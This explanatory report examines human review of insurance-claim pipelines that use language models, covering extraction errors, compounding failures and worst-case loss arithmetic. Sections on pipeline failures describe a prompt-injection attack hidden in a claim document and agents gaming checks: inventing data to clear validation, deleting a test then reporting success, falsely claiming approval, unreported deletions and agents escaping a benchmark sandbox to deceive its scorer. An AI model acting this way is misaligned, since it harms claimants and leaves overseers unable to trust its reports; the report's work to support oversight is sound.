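# Human Review of Fully Automated Decisions That Rely on Large Language Models

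## What fully automated language-model decisions are

A fully automated decision is one that takes effect before any person has examined it. Ordinary software has made these decisions for decades, for example by declining a card payment or issuing a penalty for a late tax return. Most of these systems need their input in fixed fields, such as a date or an amount. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can instead take a doctor's letter or a police report and return a figure or a category. Insurers, banks and public bodies can therefore automate decisions that used to require somebody to read the file. A language-model pipeline is a chain of automated steps in which a large language model does at least one step. Insurance offers a clear example of such a pipeline, because insurers receive claims as free text and decide how much money to pay.

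### How a language model can be fluent and wrong

A large language model produces text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. According to *Operationalizing LLMs* (Balona, 2025), a guide for the Society of Actuaries, developers train a network with billions of adjustable numbers on vast amounts of text, then tune it for tasks such as following instructions. If a model is given a medical report and asked which body part the patient injured, it computes a likely continuation, which is usually correct because the report contains the answer. But next-token prediction does not include a step that checks the finished sentence against the facts. Developers can add checks around the model, and better models err less often, though wrong answers are still worded as confidently as right ones. These errors are usually called "hallucinations", a word that suits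 invention better than misreading, but a model that processes documents can do either.

In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to extract the main body part injured, the number of body parts injured and the cause of injury from 3,000 synthetic workers' compensation claims (claims for injuries at work). A software setting forced every answer into the required form, but the answers could still be wrong. The researchers labelled 100 of the claims themselves and found that the model had chosen the right category of body part in 91% of them and the right category of cause in 83%. Current models would probably do better. The researchers also stored every output, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next even with its randomness setting at zero.

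Adding these imperfect extractions to a statistical model of claim cost still reduced its prediction error by 18% on claims held back for testing. That gain is an average over many claims and does not help a claimant whose injury the language model misread. Hatzesberger and Nonneman hold that experts must always review language-model output in actuarial work, a standard that fully automated decisions fail by definition.

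### A step in the process, or an assistant

*ActuaryGPT*, a 2024 paper by Balona in the *British Actuarial Journal*, distinguishes two uses of language models. In a "direct" application, the model performs a distinct step in the process, such as sorting claims into categories from their written descriptions. In an "assistance" application, it helps an actuary with a task, for example by drafting a summary of a report on reserves. The difference matters for review because an actuary who asked for a summary will normally read it, even if quickly, while the output of a direct application goes straight to the next step unless someone has built in a check.

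Balona follows a motor claim through seven stages: reporting, adjusting, investigating, negotiating, agreement, payment and compliance. A model could fill in the claim record from a phone transcript, summarize police and medical reports, grade the claim's severity and identify signs of fraud. Balona expected less direct use in negotiation, agreement and payment, which involve dealings between people. In one of Balona's examples of early-stage use, the model grades a minor collision as low severity, and the adjuster, the employee who investigates and values claims, may then not need to look further. A grade meant to help the adjuster set priorities can therefore determine whether anyone examines the claim.

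### Levels of human involvement

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets standards for the authorities that oversee insurers. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) includes autonomy, meaning the extent to which people take part in the final decision, among the criteria for judging how risky a system is. Four arrangements cover most of the range of human involvement.

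With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. For example, an insurance adjuster receives the model's estimate of a claim's cost and the pages it is based on, then accepts or changes the figure before it enters the insurer's books.

With a *human on the loop*, outputs take effect automatically while a person watches and can intervene. For example, small payments go out through the day while a claims supervisor tracks their number and total amount on a screen and can halt them.

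*Review after the fact* comes later still. An auditor pulls a sample of last month's paid claims and compares each payment with its file. The insurer can correct any errors the auditor finds, but by then some claimants have had the wrong amount for weeks.

Under *no review*, nobody looks at the model's individual decisions. For example, a model gives every closed claim a code for the cause of injury, the code goes into a database, and analysts use the totals without opening the claim files.

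A decision is fully automated unless a human in the loop actually examines the case. Approval without such an examination is nominal review. The phrase "human oversight" in a company's policy is therefore not very informative, since it could describe the adjuster, the supervisor or the auditor. Most pipelines will also mix these arrangements, automating routine cases and escalating doubtful or expensive ones, which means sending them to a person for decision.

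### The money behind an injury claim

An insurance claim for an injury can involve years of surgery, rehabilitation and lost wages, and the insurer has to estimate its cost long before the last bill arrives. The case reserve is the insurer's estimate of what an open claim will still cost. Adding the amount already paid gives the incurred loss. If an insurer has paid $12,000 for an operation and expects to pay another $30,000 for treatment and lost wages, the case reserve is $30,000 and the incurred loss is $42,000. Actuarial Review, the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society, gives incurred loss as an example of a figure an AI agent could calculate when the field for it is blank.

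Actuaries split losses into frequency, which is how often claims occur, and severity, which is how much each one costs. The expected loss is frequency multiplied by severity. Five claims a year per 100 policies, at an average of $20,000 each, come to $1,000 per policy, and the premium has to cover that plus expenses. Case reserves affect both this calculation and the insurer's accounts. If they are too low across the board, the insurer reports profits it has not made, and it may also underestimate severity and charge too little the following year.

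### A pipeline with 100,000 claims a year

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 injury claims a year, about 1,900 a week. Its pipeline extracts the facts from the medical and accident documents (what happened, when, which injury, what treatment), sets a case reserve and pays the small claims. Larger payments go to an adjuster, but the pipeline has already recorded the reserves on those claims before the adjuster opens the file. Having people examine every claim for fifteen minutes would take about 480 hours a week, or about thirteen full-time employees, and much of the commercial case for the pipeline is that the insurer does not have to employ them.

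*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of the part that reads the documents, funded by the Casualty Actuarial Society's working group on AI. The program extracts information from each document separately, then combines the results into one record per claim. The scheme has 36 variables, from injury severity to predicted final cost and recommended reserve. Two clinicians rated the extractions on a five-point scale, and accuracy was 4 or higher in every category of variable. When the researchers grouped claims by the extracted severity before running a standard reserving projection, the error in the projected total cost fell from 6.5% to 4.0%.

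These results are encouraging, but two limits apply directly to the insurer above. The researchers tested 14 of the 36 variables, and the recommended reserve was not one of them. The files were also synthetic. A language model wrote the adjuster notes, phone transcripts and letters for each claim from a single master profile so that dates and medical details would agree throughout, whereas real claim files contain contradictions and bad scans.

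Lieberthal and colleagues also built in safeguards. The program restricts many answers to fixed lists, requires a reason with evidence from the documents for each answer, attaches confidence scores and checks that related figures are consistent. The researchers warn that a coherent but incorrect extraction can still pass these checks. If the model mistakes an old back injury for the new one, the severity, stated reason and predicted cost will be consistent but wrong.

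The insurer's outputs differ in whom they affect. A payment is a decision about a person because it determines whether the claimant gets the full amount due, less, or nothing. Determining whether a claim is small enough to skip the adjuster is also a decision about a person. A case reserve, at least in principle, is used only in the accounts. It does not affect the claimant's entitlement, and most claimants will never learn the figure. Codes for the cause of injury are in the same category as reserves. All of these outputs depend on the extracted facts, so one misread date can make both a payment and a reserve wrong.

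The IAIS makes a similar distinction in its risk criteria, rating a system that determines claim payouts as riskier than one that retrieves documents. Some of the criteria concern policyholders, such as how easily the insurer can reverse an outcome, and others concern the insurer, such as the financial impact if a system fails.

In practice, model outputs meant for an insurer's accounts can also affect people. An adjuster who can see the reserve while negotiating may treat it as a target. In workers' compensation, an employer's premium can depend on its claims record, so an inflated reserve may cost the employer money. The variables that Lieberthal and colleagues define for actuarial use include the claimant's fraud risk and a rating of the claimant's cooperation that runs from "excellent" to "adversarial". These labels have little effect on anyone as entries in a pricing dataset, but if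 a later step uses them to choose which claims to delay, they become decisions about people, even if nobody has changed the model.

### How far insurers have gone

The best evidence on adoption in Europe comes from the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisor. The survey covers 347 insurers in 25 countries and their use of generative AI, the class of systems that produce text, images or other content and that includes large language models. Nearly two-thirds of the insurers were using it, and most were still at the proof-of-concept stage, testing whether an application works. Another 23% planned to adopt it within three years, according to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), an account of the results by the law firm DLA Piper.

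EIOPA (2026) found that 64% of the reported applications were in back-office work, including data extraction from invoices and medical reports, which is the first step of the injury pipeline. The other 36% deal with customers, mainly as chatbots and voicebots. Andres Lehtmets, writing on AI in insurance distribution, reports that 75% of these customer-facing applications are still at proof of concept. The insurers named hallucination more often than any other risk.

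Insurers were cautious about autonomy, and systems that support a human decision were common. DLA Piper classes 84 of the survey's 957 applications (about 9%) as agentic, meaning that they carry out tasks with a high degree of independence. Most of the 84 were at an early stage, but a few were already running, such as chatbots that give information on claims. Mitton and Smith (2026), in *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, likewise report that keeping a human in the loop remained a core principle and that insurers were reluctant to let agents work freely.

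The 9% does not measure the share of applications that decide without a person. A simple extraction step that writes a reserve into the ledger is not an agent, but the reserve is a fully automated decision if nobody has examined it. An agent that prepares a settlement letter for an adjuster to sign leaves the decision to the adjuster. To find out how many decisions take effect unexamined, a supervisor has to ask for that number for each output.

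Insurers have been slower to write AI policies than to use AI. EIOPA found that 49% of the insurers had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. Mitton and Smith report that almost 70% of those already using generative AI had one, so roughly three in ten were using it without such a policy.

EIOPA (2025) opened the survey in mid-May of that year, so the answers are well over a year old, a long time in this field. Later sources point the same way but don't replace it. Supervisors around the world told IAIS that generative AI was spreading but still confined to a limited number of insurers in most jurisdictions, with claims handling among the leading uses. IAIS's *Global Insurance Market Report (GIMAR)* (2025), published that December, also records low adoption of autonomous AI in dealings with consumers. In September 2026, Intelligent Insurer's *Only 6% of insurers trust general-purpose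 AI for high-consequence decisions* reported that 83% of the global market was prepared to let AI carry out repeatable operational work, though most insurers would allow this only with an insurance-specific or governed model. These figures measure attitudes rather than deployment, but the gap between them suggests that much will depend on whether a task is classed as repeatable operational work or as a high-consequence decision. Paying a small injury claim could plausibly be classed as either.

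### What governance has to secure

Whoever governs such a pipeline must ensure that it is accurate and compliant, and that the people it affects are treated ethically. Accuracy means that the extracted facts match the documents and that the reserves and payments follow from those facts. Compliance means that each decision meets the law and that the figures meet the rules that bind the professionals who sign them. Ethical treatment means that the insurer deals fairly with claimants, gives them reasons they can understand and corrects its mistakes. IAIS covers much the same ground under four headings: accountability, robustness, explainability, and fairness with redress.

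A pipeline can succeed on one count and fail on another. One that handles 99% of claims correctly may concentrate its errors on claimants whose medical records are in a foreign language, and the overall rate will not show this. An accurate and fair pipeline can still break the law if claimants have a right to reach a person and no person is available. An insurer can also have a complete set of signed approvals for incorrect reserves.

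The same applies when an insurer buys the system from a vendor, since IAIS holds insurers responsible for the systems they use and for the outcomes. When a system is hard to explain, as language models are, IAIS lets the insurer compensate with other measures, the first of which is more human oversight. This relies heavily on the overseers, who at the insurer above would receive 1,900 new files a week.

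## Finding where the pipeline can go wrong

Whoever oversees those 1,900 files a week can stop an error only if something about it looks wrong. Some failures halt the software or leave a field empty, and a simple program will find them, but others put a believable figure in the right field. The kind of failure depends a good deal on the step where the mistake occurs, so it helps to follow one claim through the pipeline.

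Suppose a warehouse worker injures a knee in a fall. The file contains a scanned accident report, a hospital letter, a table of physiotherapy charges and the transcript of a phone call. The pipeline reads the documents, extracts the facts, combines them into one record and calculates a case reserve. It then either pays the claim or refers it to an adjuster.

### Reading the documents

A scanner can drop a page or turn an 8 into a 3. Comparing the number of pages received with the number processed will reveal the dropped page, but nobody will notice the changed digit if the amount is still possible. The prototype by Lieberthal and colleagues skips any document below a minimum length, typically 50 characters. This removes empty files but not a scan whose lower half is illegible.

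A submitted document can also contain instructions to the model. A dishonest claimant could add a line in white letters on a white background with instructions to grade the injury as severe and approve payment. A person looking at the page wouldn't see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A successful attack looks like an ordinary claim for a severe injury. Comparing the extracted text with an image of the page would expose the white letters, but not an instruction in normal type on page 40 of a medical report.

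In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of language-model agents. There were 3.9 papers on attacks for every one on defences. About two-thirds of the papers dealt with attacks through the model's input, such as prompt injection. Fewer than 5% dealt with what an agent then does, such as misusing a tool, which in a claims pipeline may be the payment system. Hossain et al. also warn that the effects of an injected instruction may not show until the agent has taken many further actions.

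### Extracting the facts

The model can record information from a document incorrectly. For example, it might record that surgery is planned when the hospital letter says only that the worker may need it. It might also enter $120 as the total for physiotherapy when the table lists twelve sessions at $120 each, or $1,440 in all. A range check would accept $120 because physiotherapy can cost that much. Multiplying the price by the number of sessions would reveal the error, but only if someone has programmed that check. The model can also confuse units, for example by entering a weekly wage in a field for monthly pay.

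Requiring the model to quote its evidence helps catch invented facts, since a program can search the document for the quoted words. It helps less with the surgery error, where the model misreads a real quotation. Omissions are even harder to catch. An empty required field is easy to spot, but if the letter mentions a second injury and the record has room for only one, the record won't show that anything is missing.

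There is little evidence on how often such errors occur in claims work. The accuracy ratings that Lieberthal and colleagues report come from 20 synthetic claims, with GPT-4o mini as the main model. Two pharmacists in fellowship training scored each claim on ten quality measures, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, and their scores averaged 4.01 and 4.22. These are opinions about quality, so an average of 4 out of 5 does not mean that 80% of the facts were right. The pharmacists also differed by two points or more on 38 of the 200 items they both scored, so the ratings are rather imprecise.

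The model's confidence scores were more informative. When confidence was above 0.85, the extracted values agreed with the experts more than 95% of the time. Between 0.70 and 0.85, agreement was about 85%. An insurer could use these scores to decide which claims to escalate, but if it accepted everything above 0.85, up to one value in twenty could still be wrong. A sample of 20 tidy files is also a weak basis for setting the threshold.

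About 60% of the disagreements between the pharmacists concerned neighbouring severity grades, such as moderate and major. The boundary between moderate and major matters financially because, in a separate test on 420 synthetic claims, major claims were 22% of the claims but 82% of the estimated unpaid cost. The gain from grouping claims by severity comes from this test. It concerns only the unpaid cost, about $800,000 out of a total of $28 million, and the researchers say the gain is not statistically significant.

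### Combining the documents into one record

When a worker says on the phone that their knee had hurt for years but the hospital letter attributes the damage to a fall, the pipeline has to choose between the two accounts. Lieberthal and colleagues weight documents by source: 1.0 for settlement notes, 0.95 for letters from medical providers, 0.70 for an adjuster's first notes and 0.45 for phone transcripts. The program then adjusts these weights for confidence, the document's age and its relevance to the variable. The researchers based the weights on established claims practice rather than estimating them from data. They warn that the system would systematically misclassify claims if early self-reports outweighed final medical assessments.

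A record built with bad weights looks complete and consistent, and even a reviewer who opens the file may see only a debatable judgement. The problem becomes visible when somebody compares a hundred records with their documents and finds that the errors all go in the same direction.

Later steps usually work from the combined record without returning to the documents, so they carry forward mistakes made here. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) tests this with small language models that inherit notes from an earlier step. When the models received the underlying evidence and an outdated conclusion, but no supported note giving the current conclusion, every model followed the outdated one, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points. The stronger models resisted the outdated conclusion when the current note was also present. So if the hospital later corrects its first diagnosis, the correction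 and its evidence need to reach the step that sets the reserve.

Software that shortens the record between steps can make this worse. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, distinguishes the loss of an agent's own earlier reasoning from overlooking a fact in a long document. A shorter file may help the model find the fact, but it will not restore a reason that the software has deleted. Checking the final record against the original documents, instead of the previous step's output, can catch either problem.

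### Calculating the reserve

Some pipelines have the model do the arithmetic, and others use code, which a language model may have written. Wrong code often runs without producing an error message. A program might add a payment twice when an invoice appears in two documents, or drop every claim that lacks an accident date, and still report a total that looks normal.

In a 2026 article on AI risk in the Society of Actuaries' magazine, Liu and Young cite a study by the company CodeRabbit of 470 proposed changes to open-source software, which found an average of about 11 issues in each AI-generated change and about six in each human-written one. An insurer can test reserving code on claims whose correct reserve it already knows. This takes little effort and catches a wrong formula, provided the test claims include duplicate invoices and missing dates as well as clean files. A faulty line of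 code affects every claim that reaches it, so it can cause far larger losses than a single misread letter.

### Paying or referring the claim

Suppose the insurer refers every claim above $5,000 to an adjuster. The model values the knee injury at $4,900 on one run and $5,100 on the next, so whether a person sees the claim depends on which run the insurer uses. A single output doesn't show this instability, but running a sample of claims twice will reveal it at modest cost. A model that gives the same answer twice may still be wrong both times.

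The supplier can also change the model without telling the insurer or changing the model's name in the insurer's software. If the new version values knee injuries 4% higher, the insurer sees average reserves rise and may blame medical inflation or a run of worse accidents. The insurer could distinguish a model change from a real change in claims by processing the same set of old claims every day, because those claims stay the same. Controlling such updates is part of release and monitoring.

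### How errors accumulate along a chain

The knee claim went through five steps. If each step is right on 99% of claims and the failures are independent, 95.1% of claims (0.99^5) will have no error. Of 100,000 claims a year, about 4,900 would contain at least one error, even though each step fails on only about 1,000. With ten such steps, the share of claims with no error falls to 90.4%. With five steps that are each right on 95% of claims, that share is 77.4%.

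Failures are rarely independent, but assuming that they are gives a figure close to the worst case, as long as each step is 99% correct in actual use. If the five steps always failed on different claims, 95.0% of claims would be free of error. If all five failed on the same 1,000 claims, perhaps because the scans were illegible, 99% would be.

The formula usually misleads because that condition isn't met. Teams tend to test each step separately on clean input, and a reserving step that is 99% right on tidy records may do much worse on the records that the earlier steps produce. If the team measures each step on claims that all the earlier steps got right, the multiplication is exact, without assuming independence. It still leaves out any later check that repairs a mistake, and it counts a misspelled street name the same as a missed amputation. It also doesn't show whether the 4,900 errors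 are scattered or share one cause, which matters more than the count when estimating the worst-case loss.

Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested longer chains in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional domains and asked for edits that a second instruction could reverse. In one case, a model split an accounting ledger into a file for each type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merged the files back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. They chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits, and wrote a scoring program for each domain that compared content and ignored harmless changes such as writing 200 g as 0.2 kg.

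By the end, the three strongest models in the test (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Across all 19 models, the average was 50%. Most models handled Python code without loss, but earnings statements were among the harder documents.

The multiplication rule overestimated the loss in these results. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content over one round trip. Ten round trips at that rate would leave 56%, but Laban and colleagues measured 71.5%. The loss was perhaps smaller because the edits repeat and a damaged passage has less left to lose. A short test was also a poor guide to which model would preserve more content in a longer one. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

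About 80% of the total loss came from a few round trips that each lowered the score by 10 to 30 points or more, although the averages make the decline look gradual. Many other round trips left the document nearly intact. At least one of these large drops occurred in 55% of GPT 5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Rare, severe errors are hard to find with spot checks. If one claim file in a hundred contains such an error, a reviewer who opens 20 files at random has an 82% chance of seeing none.

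Laban and colleagues also separated deleted content from altered content. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly altered it. Counting the entries in a ledger before and after an edit can reveal deleted entries but not altered amounts. A better model may therefore make fewer errors, but simple checks like this may miss a larger share of them. Asking another language model to compare the two versions is also unreliable. When the researchers had GPT 5.4 judge how similar two documents were, its ratings agreed only moderately with the purpose-built scores.

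Two further results are relevant to injury claims, whose files are often long and full of documents that matter little to the decision. GPT 5.4's final score was 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of about 10,000. When the researchers removed related documents that the task did not need, its score in the main test rose from 71.5% to 77.8%. An insurer can therefore split up long files and send the model only the relevant pages, but choosing those pages adds another step that can fail.

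The 25% figure does not predict how a claims pipeline will perform, because the pipeline extracts facts from a file rather than rewriting it 20 times. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that production systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools. Giving the models basic tools did not help in the experiment, where GPT 5.4 dropped to 68.3%, but the researchers had not optimized that setup.

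Newer models did much better. GPT-4o finished at 14.7%, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, finished at 71.5%. Today's leading models came out after the experiment and probably lose even less, but an insurer would have to test them on its own documents to find out how much less.

### When an agent games the check

The failures described so far are mistakes. An agent with a goal and access to tools can also satisfy a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose an agent has to clear all validation errors before the nightly payment run. It could find the missing accident date in the hospital letter, or it could enter any date that clears the error. The validation report would be clean in both cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls such behaviour cheating, without implying an intent to deceive, and warns that it could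 mislead users where success is hard to verify.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

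| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Newer models generally cheat less. Claude Opus's cheating rate fell from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5, and the Gemini 4 models all cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences mean little because the estimates are imprecise. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. A model that rarely cheats may do less well on other tests. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in material the agent reads. This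 resistance could matter more for an insurer that accepts documents from the public.

How often agents cheat also depends on what they can see. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Seeing an AI reviewer reject a cheat did little to deter agents, since 34% still cheated afterward.

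Many claims pipelines resemble that setup because they accept whatever passes the automated checks. If agents also share a log of how earlier claims passed, one agent's successful shortcut can spread to the others. The evidence from Vaid suggests that an insurer that catches an agent cheating should remove the cheat from the shared log as well as reject it. An extraction step that only fills in fixed fields and never sees other agents' work is much less exposed to this risk.

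### Errors that reached live systems and clients

This behaviour also occurs outside tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that accompanies a 2026 report on frontier AI risk, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misstatements of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent updating a set of software tests could not convert one of them, so it deleted that test and then reported that it had converted the tests. Its internal reasoning mentioned the deletion. A program could have exposed the deletion in seconds by comparing the list of tests before and after the change. In other sessions, agents merged changes into a project's main code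 without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. To guard against false claims of approval, the software that merges the change has to look up the approval itself and ignore what the agent writes about it.

In the most serious case of 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. No control stopped the agents when they sent the first message. Such a control would not have needed to interpret the messages, because any contact between agents broke the rules of the test.

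Liu and Young note that organizations have come under scrutiny after AI-assisted reports turned out to contain invented citations. An invented citation has an author, a year and a plausible title, so a reader who checks only the argument and the layout will miss it. Someone needed to look up every reference before the report went to the client. For the knee claim, the equivalent check is to open the hospital letter at the page the pipeline cites and see whether it says surgery is planned.

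## Estimating the worst-case loss

An insurer can budget for a pipeline that gets about 500 claims wrong every year. A pipeline that gets 400 wrong in most years and 10,400 wrong in one year in a hundred has the same average, but its worst year costs about 21 times as much as an average year. Tail risk is the chance of a loss far above the expected one, and it is the main financial argument for having people review a pipeline's output.

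The loss becomes very large only if four conditions hold: the pipeline handles a large number of claims; a common-cause error, meaning one fault that makes many outputs wrong at once, can affect a large share of them; the fault can continue for months if nobody examines the outputs; and the insurer cannot easily undo the resulting payments and refusals. Some pipelines do not meet all four conditions. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a 2026 guide for companies that buy insurance, gives a similar account of how AI changes losses, although Chubb has an interest in the subject because it sells such insurance.

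### The same average with a different worst year

If the insurer with 100,000 injury claims a year has a pipeline that gets 0.5% of them wrong, at a cost of $2,000 per error, its expected loss is $1m a year from 500 errors.

Suppose first that the errors are independent, so a mistake on one claim doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The yearly number of errors then has a standard deviation of about 22. The 1-in-200-year loss, which a year's losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding, is about 558 errors, or $1.1m. EU capital requirements for insurers are based on the same probability.

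High volume helps in this case. With only 1,000 claims a year, the insurer would expect 5 errors, and the 1-in-200-year figure would be 12, which is 2.4 times the average. With 100,000 claims, the 1-in-200-year figure would be only 12% above the average. This is the law of large numbers, on which insurance depends. High volume is therefore dangerous only when errors have a common cause.

Now suppose that the error rate is 0.4% in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year a fault raises it to 10.4%. The average is still 0.5% (0.99 × 0.4% + 0.01 × 10.4%), but the bad year has 10,400 errors and costs $20.8m. A bad year has a 1% chance, which is above the 0.5% threshold for a 1-in-200-year loss, so that loss is now about $20.8m. An analyst who knows only the average error rate cannot tell which of the two pipelines the insurer has.

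Nobody knows whether the fault really occurs in one year out of 100, and the result is very sensitive to that figure. If the fault occurs in one year out of 250, the 1-in-200-year loss drops to about $0.9m, even though a loss of $20.8m is still possible. The average loss over the worst 0.5% of years falls much less, to about $16.8m. Anyone judging a pipeline should ask for that average too, because the 1-in-200-year loss can exclude a fault that occurs slightly less often than once in 200 years.

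### How correlation increases the spread

The difference between the two pipelines comes from correlation between errors. If N is the number of claims, p the average error rate and ρ the correlation between errors on any two claims in the same year, the variance of the yearly number of errors is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

If errors are independent, ρ is zero, the bracket equals 1 and the standard deviation is 22 errors. For the pipeline with the occasional fault, ρ is the variance of the yearly error rate divided by p(1 − p), or about 0.02. The formula multiplies this small correlation by almost 100,000, so the bracket becomes about 1,990 and the standard deviation rises to 995 errors, or $2m. The error rate across the insurer's 100,000 claims therefore varies as much as it would across about 50 independent claims.

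The formula is a useful warning but a poor way to estimate the loss in the worst year. Adding 2.6 standard deviations to the average, as one would for a bell curve, gives $6.1m instead of $20.8m. Losses stay near $0.8m for decades and then jump, so they do not follow a bell curve. To estimate the size of the jump, the insurer has to describe a specific fault and work out how many claims it would affect.

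### How one fault reaches many claims

This can happen in ordinary ways. A programmer introduces a faulty line into the reserving code, a supplier replaces the model, or someone gives phone transcripts too much weight relative to medical letters. The same mistake then affects every later claim. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives an example from manufacturing in which a badly calibrated camera system approves an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

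The yearly chance of a serious fault can easily reach one in 100. If the insurer makes ten changes a year to its model, instructions or code, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious fault that testing misses, the yearly chance is about 1%. The share of the business a fault affects varies more. If one hospital group supplies 5% of all claims and a fault causes errors in half of them, the overall error rate rises by 2.5 percentage points instead of 10, and the bad year costs $5.8m.

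Common-cause errors also tend to go in one direction, so their effects add up. A misread table, for example, could make every physiotherapy bill too high. Scattered errors include both overpayments and underpayments, which partly cancel in the insurer's accounts, though not for the claimants.

### How long a fault lasts

The $20.8m figure is for a fault that lasts all year. The table shows the cost of the bad year if the insurer finds and fixes the fault sooner.

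| Time until the insurer fixes the fault | Extra wrong claims | Loss in the bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 192 | $1.2m |
| 1 month | 833 | $2.5m |
| 3 months | 2,500 | $5.8m |
| 1 year | 10,000 | $20.8m |

If the fault is corrected after a week, the 1-in-200-year loss is about $1.2m, close to the figure for independent errors. Detection speed therefore matters most in this example. Halving the ordinary error rate would save $0.4m in a bad year, whereas finding the fault after one month instead of three would save $3.3m.

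A fault this large should be easy to find, since it raises the number of wrong claims from about 8 a week to 200, and even a small random sample of files would probably include one. But if nobody checks the files, the insurer depends on complaints. Overpaid claimants have little reason to complain, and underpaid claimants may not know what they were due. A fault that adds only 0.3 percentage points is much harder to notice, but it costs just $0.6m over a full year. The tail-risk argument is therefore strongest for a large fault in a pipeline that nobody samples.

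### What the insurer can undo

An insurer that overpays by $2,000 can ask for the money back, but some claimants will have spent it and some recoveries will cost more than they bring in. The loss per error should be what remains of the $2,000 after recoveries. If the insurer recovers half of each overpayment, the worst year costs about $10.4m.

Underpayments are easier to correct because the insurer still has the money. The claimant bears the loss first, and the insurer later pays interest, compensation and the cost of reopening files. A worker who went without physiotherapy for six months may also have lost mobility that a late payment does not restore.

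Case reserves are the easiest outputs to reverse, since correcting one means changing an entry in the accounts. But a small bias on every claim can add up to more than large errors on a few. If reserves average $20,000 and a new model version sets all 100,000 of them 4% too low, total reserves are $80m too low. The insurer owes claimants the same amount either way, so the $80m isn't a loss, but the shortfall distorts its reported profits and its future premiums. Liu and Young warn that errors can spread this way, when a bad assumption in one actuarial model feeds into another.

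### What a clean test can rule out

Before launch, an insurer normally tests the pipeline on claims whose correct answers it knows. Suppose it tests 300 and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would mean 1,000 wrongly decided claims a year, twice the number in the example. A pipeline with a true error rate of 0.4% would produce no errors in such a test about 30% of the time.

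With n clean cases, the upper bound on the rate is approximately 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer therefore needs about 30,000 clean cases. These cases must resemble future claims, because a test on typed letters gives no information about handwritten ones.

Even 30,000 clean cases do not bound the chance of a common-cause fault. If the insurer runs them all this spring, it learns only that the fault was absent this spring. Each year counts as one case when estimating the yearly chance of a fault, so by the same arithmetic the insurer would need about 300 years without a fault to show that the chance is below 1%. Data from calm years contain little evidence of how losses behave in a bad year. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 opinion piece, notes that banks' models before the 2008 financial crisis underestimated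 correlations under extreme stress.

An insurer can deliberately feed the pipeline illegible scans or a new form layout, or swap in a different version of the model, then measure how many claims go wrong and how long its staff take to notice. It can use these measurements in place of the guessed 10.4% and delay, although the trials do not show how often such faults will occur.

### Whether a second model makes different errors

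A cheaper alternative to human review is to have a second language model process each claim and escalate the claims on which the two models disagree. This works well only if the models make different errors.

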